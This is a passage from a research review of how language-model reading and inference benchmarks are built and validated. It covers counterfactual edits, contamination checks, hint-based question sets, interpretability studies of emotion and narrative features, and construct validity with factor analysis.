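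### Editing the passage so that the answer changes

If the last sentence said Mara "ran to answer it" instead of letting the phone ring, she would be hopeful or relieved instead of hurt. A model that answers from what people usually feel about absent guests would give the same answer to both versions, so it could be right about only one. Testers can therefore count a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right. The paired sentences of the Winograd Schema Challenge already worked this way.

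Changing the facts in a passage is different from rewording it without changing the answer, as Gevers and colleagues did with WinoGrande and Marcuzzo and colleagues did with fables. A lower score after rewording shows that a model is sensitive to the wording, while a wrong answer after a change of facts suggests that something other than the passage determined the answer.

The questions in MRCEval whose passages contradict common knowledge test this most directly. GPT-4o and Mistral Large (22.5%) both did far worse on them than the much smaller Mistral-7B. Ma and colleagues found that large commercial models were generally worse at these questions than small open ones, though better at noticing passages that contradict themselves. They suggest that large models remember more facts, and that small ones are better at "reasoning itself". The difference in remembered facts seems enough to explain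 the small models' advantage, because a model that never learned a fact can't answer from it instead of the passage. This explanation is also consistent with GPT-4o's mistakes about causal stories that conflicted with general knowledge.

A model can fail this check without misreading the passage. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of Italy may assume that the writer made a mistake and answer with the truth. That answer is wrong only if the question asks about the passage rather than the world. Questions about invented characters such as Mara avoid this problem because there are no facts about them outside the story. The models tested in MRCEval date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may follow passages more closely.

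### Stories the models have read before

Contamination is a particular problem for literature. A famous novel is likely to be online, along with summaries, study guides and essays that explain what the characters feel and what the book means. Those explanations contain the answers to the questions on an inference test.

To detect contamination, researchers usually ask a model for something it could hardly know without having seen the text. *OWL* (2025) uses two such tests. In direct probing, the model identifies the book a passage comes from. In name cloze, it fills in a character's blanked-out name. Models did very well on famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, and scored close to zero on some less prominent ones. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) uses a similar test in which the model names the author. The researchers note that a model could also recognize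 an author by style, but they simply assume that the models they tested had not learned each author's style well enough to do so.

Researchers can also measure how readily an open-weight model, which anyone can download, reproduces a book's exact wording. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that this varied widely between books. An early version of Meta's Llama, trained on a collection containing many books, had memorized more of *Harry Potter* than of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Larger models generally memorized more, as did newer versions of Llama of about the same size. Contamination can therefore get worse when researchers run an old test on a new model.

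These methods can miss a model that knows a story without having memorized the text. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) measured how much of well-known stories models reproduced when writing in Urdu, and found a pattern typical of models that have read about a story but not memorized it. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families all reproduced the entire plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", so asking them for its moral would tell us very little about their ability to work out a moral from a text. For some books, this kind of knowledge is more useful to a model than the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Summaries written from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, those written from memory were often better.

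Testing models on texts published after their training data ends reduces the risk that they answer from prior knowledge, but those texts stop being new once later models are trained on more recent data. In da Silva and Eicher's main sample, all 150 articles were older than DeepSeek V4 Pro's training cutoff, so the researchers couldn't compare old and new articles for that model. For the other models, putting new articles in a language other than English lowered scores by 0.086, slightly more than the 0.076 drop for all models on older articles. With older articles, prior knowledge may have made up for some of what the models couldn't read, though the difference is barely distinguishable from chance.

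Unpublished stories, like the 25 that Subbiah and colleagues borrowed from their authors, are safer. Newly written ones also work until they appear online and enter the training data of later models. With either kind, a model can still rely on familiar plots. A model that has never seen Mara's story has probably seen many others about guests who don't come, so even questions about a new story need to be tested without the passage.

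### Passages made only of hints

*Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset whose passages never state the answer. One question asks which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles. The passage describes a player from Argentina who played for FC Barcelona, won the World Cup and received several Ballon d'Or awards, and the model has to infer that he is Lionel Messi.

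The dataset, QUIT, has 7,401 questions with five hints each, some written by people and many by Microsoft Copilot. The researchers arranged each set of hints in every possible selection and order, which gives 325 passages per question and about 2.4 million in all. They discarded development and test questions that any of six small models could answer without a passage, so the removal check is built into the test, at least for those models.

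They then tested systems that answer questions from a large collection of documents. A retriever searches for passages, a reranker sorts the results, and a reader, which is a language model, answers from the best ones. The best of five retrievers put a helpful passage first for only 12.9% of the questions, while the best retriever reached 60.5% when searching Wikipedia for the same questions. BM25, which matches words, fell from 45.6% on Wikipedia to zero on the hints, because the hints share almost no words with the questions. Reranking helped only a little.

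The readers' answers had to match the key exactly:

| Reader | Passages from the best retriever and reranker | Best result from any passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.4% | 62.5% |

Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right passages. But the scoring in the last column is lenient, because a question counts as answered if any one of its passages led to the right answer. This gives each model up to 325 attempts per question.

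Mozafari and colleagues conclude that even reasoning models fail to outperform smaller general-purpose ones. They base this on a single comparison, between Qwen 3 8B, their only reasoning model, and Gemma 3 4B. Qwen easily beat the other general-purpose model, the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen and Gemma also come from different companies and were trained on different data, so Gemma may know more about the people and places in the questions. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning is no help with inference.

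A follow-up, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions*, looked at what makes a hint useful. The researchers had a model list up to 20 plausible answers to a question and decide which of them each hint fitted. If *C* is the set of candidates and *V* the set that fits the hint, the hint's convergence is:

convergence = 1 − (|*V*| − 1) / |*C*|

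A hint unrelated to the right answer scores 0. If five of 20 candidate footballers played for Barcelona, the hint that the player was at Barcelona scores 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. A hint that fits only Messi scores 1.

For 2,000 questions, the researchers built passages of three to five hints with high or low average convergence. All six models they tested scored 5.7 to 8.8 points higher with high convergence. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 73.1% to 78.9%. Choosing hints by their similarity to the question worked less well and lowered the scores of the two smallest models. Putting the most convergent hints first raised scores by at most 1.5 points. Clues in a story can be compared in the same way. The plate going back in the cupboard fits a widow's habit as well as an absent guest, but the unanswered phone fits the guest better.

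The follow-up weakens the earlier finding about reasoning models. Qwen 3 8B again scored below Gemma 3 4B, but by only 4 points (60.6% against 64.6%). All six models were small, because larger ones often already know the answers. Prior knowledge also limits what QUIT can show about reading. A model has to know Messi's career to recognize him, so a wrong answer could come from a failed inference or a missing fact. The passages also contain no events for a reader to connect.

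### Instructions for languages that don't exist

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce superficial patterns in text. They tried to design tasks in which knowledge of ordinary language would hinder the models. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and had models write in them. A search of eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks found matches for only one, in unrelated contexts.

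The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, and Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode. Each one attempted each task 50 times:

- In one task, they had to write a story in a language built from letter pairs that are rare in English. In the median GPT-4o story, 57% of the letter pairs were rare ones. When the prompt listed the same pairs but asked for ordinary English, only 0.2% were.
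- In another, they added an irrelevant second verb to each verb and marked it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs.
- The hardest tasks were translations with 15 or more rules. In one of them, the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning came fairly close to the answer key (a median similarity of 0.65, where 1 is identical), while GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

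Habit alone would not produce these patterns, so the study is good evidence that models can follow what a text means when it conflicts with what they have usually seen. That finding fits less well with GPT-4o's result on MRCEval, where the model mostly didn't follow passages that contradicted common knowledge. The results may differ because an explicit instruction to use an odd language leaves less doubt about what the user wants.

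Models that struggle with Zimmerman and colleagues' translations do well on established benchmarks. The researchers cite, among others, GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande and Llama 3 70B's 85.6% on SQuAD. They think some of these benchmarks probably have weak construct validity, meaning that models can score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They reject the alternative explanation that the invented languages test a different ability, because they consider abstraction from meaning a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning.

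The comparison doesn't establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The invented-language tasks require models to produce text, whereas WinoGrande and SQuAD test whether they understand it. A person can understand a grammar book and still make mistakes when writing in the language. The researchers accept that a model could fail because it has trouble producing the right form, even if it grasps the rule. They also note that models split unusual strings into many more tokens, which makes those strings harder to write. They report no human scores, so we don't know whether people would manage 17 unfamiliar rules at once. They also compare different OpenAI models, citing benchmark scores for GPT-4 but testing GPT-4o on the invented language.

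Direct evidence that a high score on a benchmark is undeserved would come from that benchmark, as when a classifier scored 72.4% on Story Cloze without reading any of the stories. A low score on some other hard task can't show this.

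## Do models reach right answers by the steps a reader would take?

GPT-4o often treated the first event a story mentioned as the cause of the next one. This gives the right answer when a story tells events in order, so the problem only showed up when Yamin and colleagues told stories backwards. A model might also answer correctly about Mara by going straight from "table for two" and "candles" to "hurt", because those words often occur together in sad stories. A reader would instead infer from the plate that a guest is missing, and from that how Mara feels.

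Removing or editing the passage can reveal that a shortcut exists. To learn what a model does when it has the whole passage, researchers either ask it for the intermediate steps along with the answer or examine the numbers it computes while processing the text.

### Asking for the steps

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, divide comprehension into five skills and give models a separate task for each:

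- locating: find the one sentence that answers a question
- inferring: find the several sentences that answer a question together
- connecting: choose the sentences that fill gaps in a text
- organizing: put subheadings in the right places
- selecting: pick out the key sentences

To answer an inferring question, a reader must combine several sentences from the document and needs no outside knowledge. One document says that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play *Hannibal and Scipio* and, four sentences later, that Thomas was educated at Exeter College. The question asks where the play's author was educated. This report calls such reasoning text-based inference, and none of the questions about Mara's motives or feelings would qualify. The researchers even dropped a question about whether a rich man was happy after he gave a king a gold cup, hoping for a fortune, and received a giant orange. Answering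 it requires knowing that people are happy when they get what they want.

For the first two skills, a model had to name the supporting sentences as well as answer the question. Xiao and colleagues tested four models from 2024, after removing questions that GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B could answer without the document. Each figure is an average over three datasets:

| Model | Locating: right sentence | Locating: wrong sentence, right answer | Inferring: right sentences | Inferring: wrong sentences, right answer |
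|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 93.2% | 4.3% | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1% | 4.5% | 46.5% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 4.8% | 37.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 2.3% | 33.9% | 18.3% |

On inferring questions, models named the wrong supporting sentences for a large share of their right answers. The share was at least 25% for Claude and 42% for Qwen, with the other models in between. These minimums assume that a model answered correctly every time it named the right sentences. The researchers conclude that models resort to shortcuts when they can't find all the supporting sentences.

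The figures probably overstate the problem, because a model's list had to match the key exactly. If it also included the harmless sentence about the play's first performance, the model was counted as having followed the wrong steps. The key is not fully reliable either, since three people checked a sample of the items and only 81% were accepted by all three. The list is also part of the model's output, and it may not match the sentences the model relied on.

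Two newer studies suggest that models often find the right sentences and still give a wrong answer, a case Xiao and colleagues don't report. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tests a system that chooses which paragraphs to read. Running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the system gave 457 wrong answers on HotpotQA, one of the datasets behind SCOP, and for 286 of them it had read every paragraph it needed. Some of the 286 were probably right answers in different words, since the scoring required an exact match. *Jev-ToM* (2026) asks models to choose both an answer and a reason for it on theory-of-mind questions. Every model chose the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason (23.8% and 13.0% for a Llama model).

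Sometimes a model gives the right answer even though the text has too little evidence to justify it. In *EviDial* (2026), three models judged signs of depression from dialogues, and each was right on 52 of 87 judgements. About four fifths of those right judgements had too little support in the dialogue. Making the models quote evidence first did not reduce the problem, presumably because the dialogues didn't contain enough of it.

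### Looking inside the model

The other approach doesn't rely on what a model writes about its steps. A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Researchers study this internal activity in several ways:

- Probing, which de Langis and colleagues used on the vegetarian stories, means training a simple classifier on this activity. If the classifier can predict, say, a character's emotion in new texts, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it when it answers.
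- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and might find that one responds to fear and another to full stops.
- Ablation means switching off selected features and seeing how the answers change. If the answers change more than they do when researchers switch off the same number of random features, the selected features helped to produce them.

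If *x* is the activity for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as a constant *b* plus a sum of feature directions *dⱼ*, each multiplied by its current strength *zⱼ*. Ablating a set *S* of features subtracts their share:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *zⱼdⱼ*

*x*′ = *x* − Σ *zⱼdⱼ*, with the second sum taken over the features in *S*

This work requires access to a model's internal activity, so researchers mostly use small models that anyone can download. None of the studies below looked inside a model released in 2026.

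### How models arrive at an emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied ten open models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They used accounts whose writers had reported their own emotion and kept only those for which the model chose the same emotion, so the findings concern right answers.

Probes predicted the emotion more accurately with each layer until about the middle of each model. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy stopped improving at around layer 10. The researchers then used activation patching, copying internal activity from the model's processing of an account of one emotion into its processing of an account of another. Copying the output of the attention units, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words, switched the model's answer to the first account's emotion, but only at certain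 middle layers. Probes alone could not have shown that these layers influence the answer.

They also examined models' internal activity to test whether models use the judgements that appraisal theory describes. CAREBench tests for these judgements through the model's answers, by asking for each step from situation to emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found a direction in the internal activity that corresponds to holding someone else responsible. Strengthening it at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it produced more "guilt". For Mara, this would be the difference between blaming the guest and blaming herself for writing the wrong date on the invitation.

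Appraisal theory predicts this shift, but the shift doesn't show that the model normally judges responsibility first and then infers the emotion. Tak and colleagues say that the judgements may merely accompany emotions in the model, or follow from them. The intervention may also have strengthened anger directly, rather than through the judgement, because the direction for blaming others resembles the direction for anger in the model's earlier layers.

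Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used sparse autoencoders on seven models and 9,870 accounts. They looked for features that were active for a particular emotion and that, when switched off, lowered the model's preference for that emotion. They found an average of 251 such features per model, a tiny fraction of the total. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off these features in one of the earliest layers that contained them changed fewer than 20% of the right answers, compared with up to about 80% in the final layers. Copying a fear account's features into an account of another emotion often made the model answer "fear".

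This is strong evidence that the features cause the answers, but weaker evidence about the steps before them. Near the last layer, a "fear" feature may represent little more than the word the model is about to write. In that case, switching it off would change the answer no matter how the model had reached it.

Disgust features were weaker than those for other emotions and tended to be active together with anger features, perhaps partly because people often feel disgust and anger together. Copying disgust features into another account often produced the answer "anger". When the researchers adjusted the strength of each selected feature, scores for disgust rose from 0.42 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average over six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The models had therefore picked up signs of disgust that were too weak to determine the answer. The gain was about as large when the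 researchers removed accounts containing words closely tied to one emotion, so the features do more than detect such words.

### Features for stories

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to stories in general. They used about 13,500 passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs and legal texts, each rated on how far it follows particular characters, how clearly its events succeed one another, and how vividly it creates a world. They kept features whose activity correlated at 0.5 or higher with the average rating. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, well under 1% of each model's features.

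The features fall roughly into the same three groups. A Llama feature for emotional experiences was grouped with characters, and a Gemma feature for chronological events was grouped with sequence. But many of the features respond to punctuation and sentence endings, and the groups were hard to separate. Switching off the character features disrupted the order of events in the models' own stories more than switching off the event features did. Without its character features, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama gave general advice on how to repair one.

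The researchers then switched off all the narrative features and retested the models. XStoryCloze is a multilingual version of Story Cloze, and OpenBookQA, the control test, asks elementary science questions that involve no narrative. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the English tests:

| Model and test | Score before | Narrative features off | Random features off |
|---|---|---|---|
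| Gemma, story endings (XStoryCloze) | 82.7% | −11.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma, blog posts (Cosmos QA) | 42.6% | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| Gemma, science (OpenBookQA) | 69.4% | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Llama, story endings (XStoryCloze) | 85.0% | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama, blog posts (Cosmos QA) | 81.2% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama, science (OpenBookQA) | 86.9% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With narrative features switched off, both models became clearly worse at choosing story endings but hardly changed on the science questions, which suggests that the features contribute something specific to stories. But the tests also differ in format, which weakens the comparison. For story endings, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two endings, while for the science questions they recorded which letter the model preferred. Cosmos QA also uses letters, so it is the fairer comparison with the science test. There, switching off narrative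 features lowered scores by only 1.6 to 2.8 points more than switching off random ones.

Gemma still chose the right ending about 71% of the time and Llama about 78%, against a chance level of 50%, so much of their ability to choose endings doesn't depend on these features. Some of it may not depend on understanding the story either, since a classifier could answer many items in the original Story Cloze from the endings alone. Gemma got worse at choosing endings in Russian, Chinese and Hindi as well as English, while Llama got reliably worse only in English.

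### When probes find more than prompts do

Internal activity can contain information that a model doesn't use in its answers. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, compared probes and prompts on two kinds of parallel. Two stories are parallel if they illustrate the same proverb, for example if a business owner and a village presenter both grow stronger through hardship. The other kind consists of phrases with matching structure in the Latin sermons of Augustine. The probe or the model had to rank a set of candidates, and the score is 1 when all the true parallels come first:

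| Method | Parallel stories | Parallel phrases in sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between phrases only | – | 0.98 |

The gap that gives the paper its title exists only for the sermons. For stories, the probe on Llama did no better than prompting it, so there is no sign that the model had information about parallel plots that it failed to use. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored much better, which shows that the task is possible, but the researchers could not probe either model.

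Even for the sermons, the gap between probes and prompts may not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and ranking candidates by distance beat every probe that used internal activity alone. The probes may have picked up on position, which the prompts hid by listing the candidates in random order. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that distance dominates the result, but still say the model encodes rhetorical structure and cannot use it.

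Among the studies using stories, de Langis and colleagues' study of the vegetarian who eats a cheeseburger shows the clearest gap between probe results and models' answers. Probes detected the contradiction far better than the models' own ratings did, at least at the sentence where it occurs. The probes did worse at the end of the story, so de Langis and colleagues suggest that models may lose access to this information as the story goes on. Llama 3.1 70B, which had some of the best probe results at the end, also gave the most accurate ratings. But a model can use earlier tokens when it answers, so the information could still be available even if a probe on the last token doesn't detect it.

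### Does the route matter?

These studies compare models with human readers, but a model may comprehend a text in a different way than people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a model that adds numbers by a method no person uses. They argue that the model can add if its method works for any numbers, whereas a model that looks up memorized sums cannot, because it fails on sums it hasn't seen. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a difference from human methods is itself a defect.

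They also warn against reading too much into failures, which may come from an extra demand in the test. For instance, language models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give each one. Asking a model to name supporting sentences could add a similar demand.

A model that reaches right answers by a different method than people use may fail on different texts. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. A short reading test works for children because their usual mistakes are known. In ROAR-Inference, for example, each wrong answer choice corresponds to a known type of mistake, so a child who avoids them all has probably understood the passage. A model could avoid them too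 and still fail on a passage that children find easy.

Both sides can accept that a method has to work on new texts. They differ over what right answers on an existing test show, and there the reply is stronger. A model that associates absent guests with hurt feelings answers the question about Mara correctly, but will be wrong if the story has her run to the phone instead. Xiao and colleagues concede that the steps a model takes wouldn't matter if it were always right. They worry about law, education and healthcare, where ordinary readers can't check the answers. They also say the only solution is to make models use the same process as experts, but that doesn't follow. A model with an unfamiliar method could be just as reliable if researchers had tested it on enough different texts.

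Looking inside a model can help test designers choose texts. For example, Shu and colleagues' study found an overlap between disgust and anger, so a model may make mistakes on stories where a character is revolted by something that is nobody's fault.

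## What does a score on these tests measure?

A model that scores 85% on an inference test has answered 85% of those items correctly. People usually want to conclude more, for example that it infers well from stories in general, or that it understands what it reads. These conclusions are about a construct, an ability that nobody can observe directly, so they need evidence beyond the score.

Anyone can check a bathroom scale with a known weight, but there is no known quantity of reading comprehension to check a test with. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described this problem in 1955, when psychologists were trying to test traits such as personality. They proposed checking whether scores behave as a theory of the construct (the trait or ability being tested) predicts, and called this construct validity.

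The psychometrician Michael Kane argued that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the test itself. A low score on ROAR-Inference may be good evidence that a child needs help with inference, but weaker evidence about a model, whose typical mistakes may differ from a child's.

### Six kinds of evidence

In 1995 Samuel Messick divided the evidence for construct validity into six aspects. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, worked out what each would mean for reading tests taken by machines. The last column shows how some inference tests fare:

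| Aspect | What it requires of a reading test | Inference tests |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Questions cover the full range of reading skills | FairytaleQA and QuAIL have no type for themes |
| Substantive | Right answers come from the intended steps | A classifier got 72.4% on Story Cloze without the stories |
| Structural | The scoring reflects the parts of the ability | Most give one percentage, but CAREBench scores each step from event to emotion |
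| Generalizability | Scores are reliable, and findings carry over to other datasets and models | Llama 3.1 resolved 90.3% or 39.5% of the same pronouns, depending on the question |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as expected | Few researchers check |
| Consequential | Using the scores doesn't lead to unfair or harmful results | Few researchers check, but GPT-4o resolved fewer pronouns in sentences about women |

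Messick's last aspect concerns the consequences of using scores, such as a school putting a child in the wrong class. For machines, Sugawara and colleagues interpret it as resistance to deliberately misleading inputs and to social bias.

They consider the substantive aspect the most important and recommend questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts and tasks that require a model to show its steps. In one example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. A model could answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" by picking out a place name, so a better test would first ask who escaped, and from where.

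Shortcuts are hard to define, however, because the same pattern can be a flaw in one test and relevant knowledge in another. If wrong endings in a dataset contain more negative words, that is a quirk of the dataset, whereas it is common sense that hosts tend to feel hurt when guests don't come. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that the difference between bias and knowledge depends on how widely a pattern holds. If a model can answer a question about Mara from what hosts usually feel, the question could therefore be a valid test of common sense but a poor test of reading, which is Kane's point about interpretations.

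### How benchmark makers justify their tests

For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 reviewers examined how 445 language model benchmarks support their claims. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and the reviewers made the final selection. They then answered 21 questions about each benchmark:

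| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Offers some evidence of its validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, meaning the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. The definition of "inference" would probably count as contested, since even "global inference" has two meanings in reading research. About 43% of the benchmarks reused items from older ones, as MRCEval does, and 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with an answer key.

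The percentages don't show how many of the benchmarks are invalid, because a test can be good even if its makers never defend it. The 53.4% also includes some makers who only argued that their design was realistic. The reviewing was somewhat subjective too. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

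- Define the ability and state what the definition leaves out.
- Measure only that ability.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of possible items.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the test's validity.

Inference is particularly hard to test on its own, because knowledge-based inference needs knowledge by definition. The researchers suggest testing the necessary knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. For Mara's story, that could mean first asking whether ten is late for dinner. A model that knows this but can't say why she put the plate back has failed at inference. Tests in other fields have the same problem. The makers of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, attribute part of its difficulty to reading comprehension, so its scores partly measure reading.

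### Which parts of a story the tests cover

Messick's content aspect concerns whether a test covers enough of its construct. Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) examined this for narrative tests as a group in *NARRABENCH*. They drew on literary theory to define fifty tasks in four areas: the story itself, its narration (such as point of view and style), its discourse (how it orders and reveals events) and its situation in the world (such as genre and the author's intent). For each task they specified how much text the judgement concerns, the form of the answer, and how much reasonable answers can differ.

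Their search found 78 benchmarks, but only 39 had public data. Ten of these matched a task on all three criteria, although the paper implies seven elsewhere. The researchers estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the fifty tasks. Nineteen benchmarks test the story itself, compared with two for narration and five each for the other areas. Almost none test events, style, perspective or how a story creates suspense or surprise.

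The answer keys are a more serious problem for inference. Hamilton and colleagues classify characters' motives, the causes of events and the moral of a story as matters on which reasonable readers can disagree, yet all but two of the 39 benchmarks fix the correct answers in advance. MORABLES, for example, which they count as a test of morals, accepts only one moral per fable.

The 27% depends heavily on the list of tasks and on how the researchers searched for benchmarks. FairytaleQA isn't among the benchmarks they matched to tasks, although more than a quarter of its questions are about causes. They also left out event datasets that weren't ready to use as benchmarks. They give all fifty tasks equal weight and acknowledge that nobody has tested how much each one matters for comprehension.

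One study ran three models on seven of the benchmarks and found that their abilities varied widely by task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B got 100% on a test of emotions but 0% on a test of the order of events, on which the smaller Llama 3 8B got 59.5%. A score of exactly zero seems more likely to come from answers the scoring program couldn't read than from an inability to put events in order.

Hamilton and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume skills such as recognizing perspective can be measured separately. Testing this assumption means examining how scores on different tests relate to one another.

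### Does a score reflect the inference or the format?

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. The idea is easy to apply to inference. Suppose that researchers give many models four tests, covering causal and emotional inference, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. These invented correlations show how similarly two tests rank the models, where 1 means identically:

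| | Causal, multiple choice | Emotional, multiple choice | Causal, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, multiple choice | 0.8 | | |
| Causal, written | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Emotional, written | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. The invented tests have neither. The two causal tests correlate at only 0.4, while the two multiple-choice tests, which are supposed to measure different abilities, correlate at 0.8. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two tests have in common, which is 16% for the causal pair and 64% for the multiple-choice pair. These scores mostly measure how well a model handles the test format, so a report that one model is "better at causes" would be misleading.

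Real benchmarks can show a similar pattern. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety, and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. They grouped these by what their makers say they measure. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. Summarization was the only ability whose rankings were distinct from the others. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

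The researchers also examined benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) to see what made two rankings similar. A shared format predicted similarity better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer helped predict similarity. However, many of the benchmarks graded by a model seem to test refusal, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from the difference between testing safety and testing ability.

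Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, seems to measure something else. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This makes sense because the item, like QuAIL's unanswerable questions, requires recognizing what a text leaves open. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads carelessly.

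### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Comparing pairs of tests becomes unwieldy when there are dozens of them. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain all the correlations at once. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes how to apply it to models: tasks take the place of the questions in a psychological test, and models take the place of the people. If *xᵢ* is a model's score on test *i*, the simplest version of the latent factor model is:

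*xᵢ* = *Lᵢ*₁*f*₁ + *Lᵢ*₂*f*₂ + … + *eᵢ*

*f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's levels on the hidden factors. The loadings *Lᵢ*₁ and *Lᵢ*₂ measure how much test *i* depends on each factor, and *eᵢ* covers everything specific to that test, such as its wording. If causal and emotional inference were separate abilities, the causal tests would load mainly on one factor and the emotional tests on the other, whatever their format. In the invented example, the factors would instead be multiple choice and writing.

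*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In one, every benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the others, which the paper regards as the unstated assumption of many leaderboards. In the other, a single general ability explains all the correlations between benchmarks.

The evidence is closer to the second. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and finds at most two further factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations between all its benchmarks, including WinoGrande, the test of pronouns, though some of these correlations may rest on as few as five models.

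A general factor doesn't show that models use one mechanism for everything. Larger, better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so scores on different tests would correlate even if the underlying abilities were separate. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models a set of psychological tests, the first of two dimensions correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

Kearns, who also co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, tried to separate ability from model size in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). The thesis used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and judgements about causes. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and this factor tracked model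 size.

Kearns then made two changes. The first rescaled each score *p*, using the chance level *c*:

*y* = log[(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *p*)]

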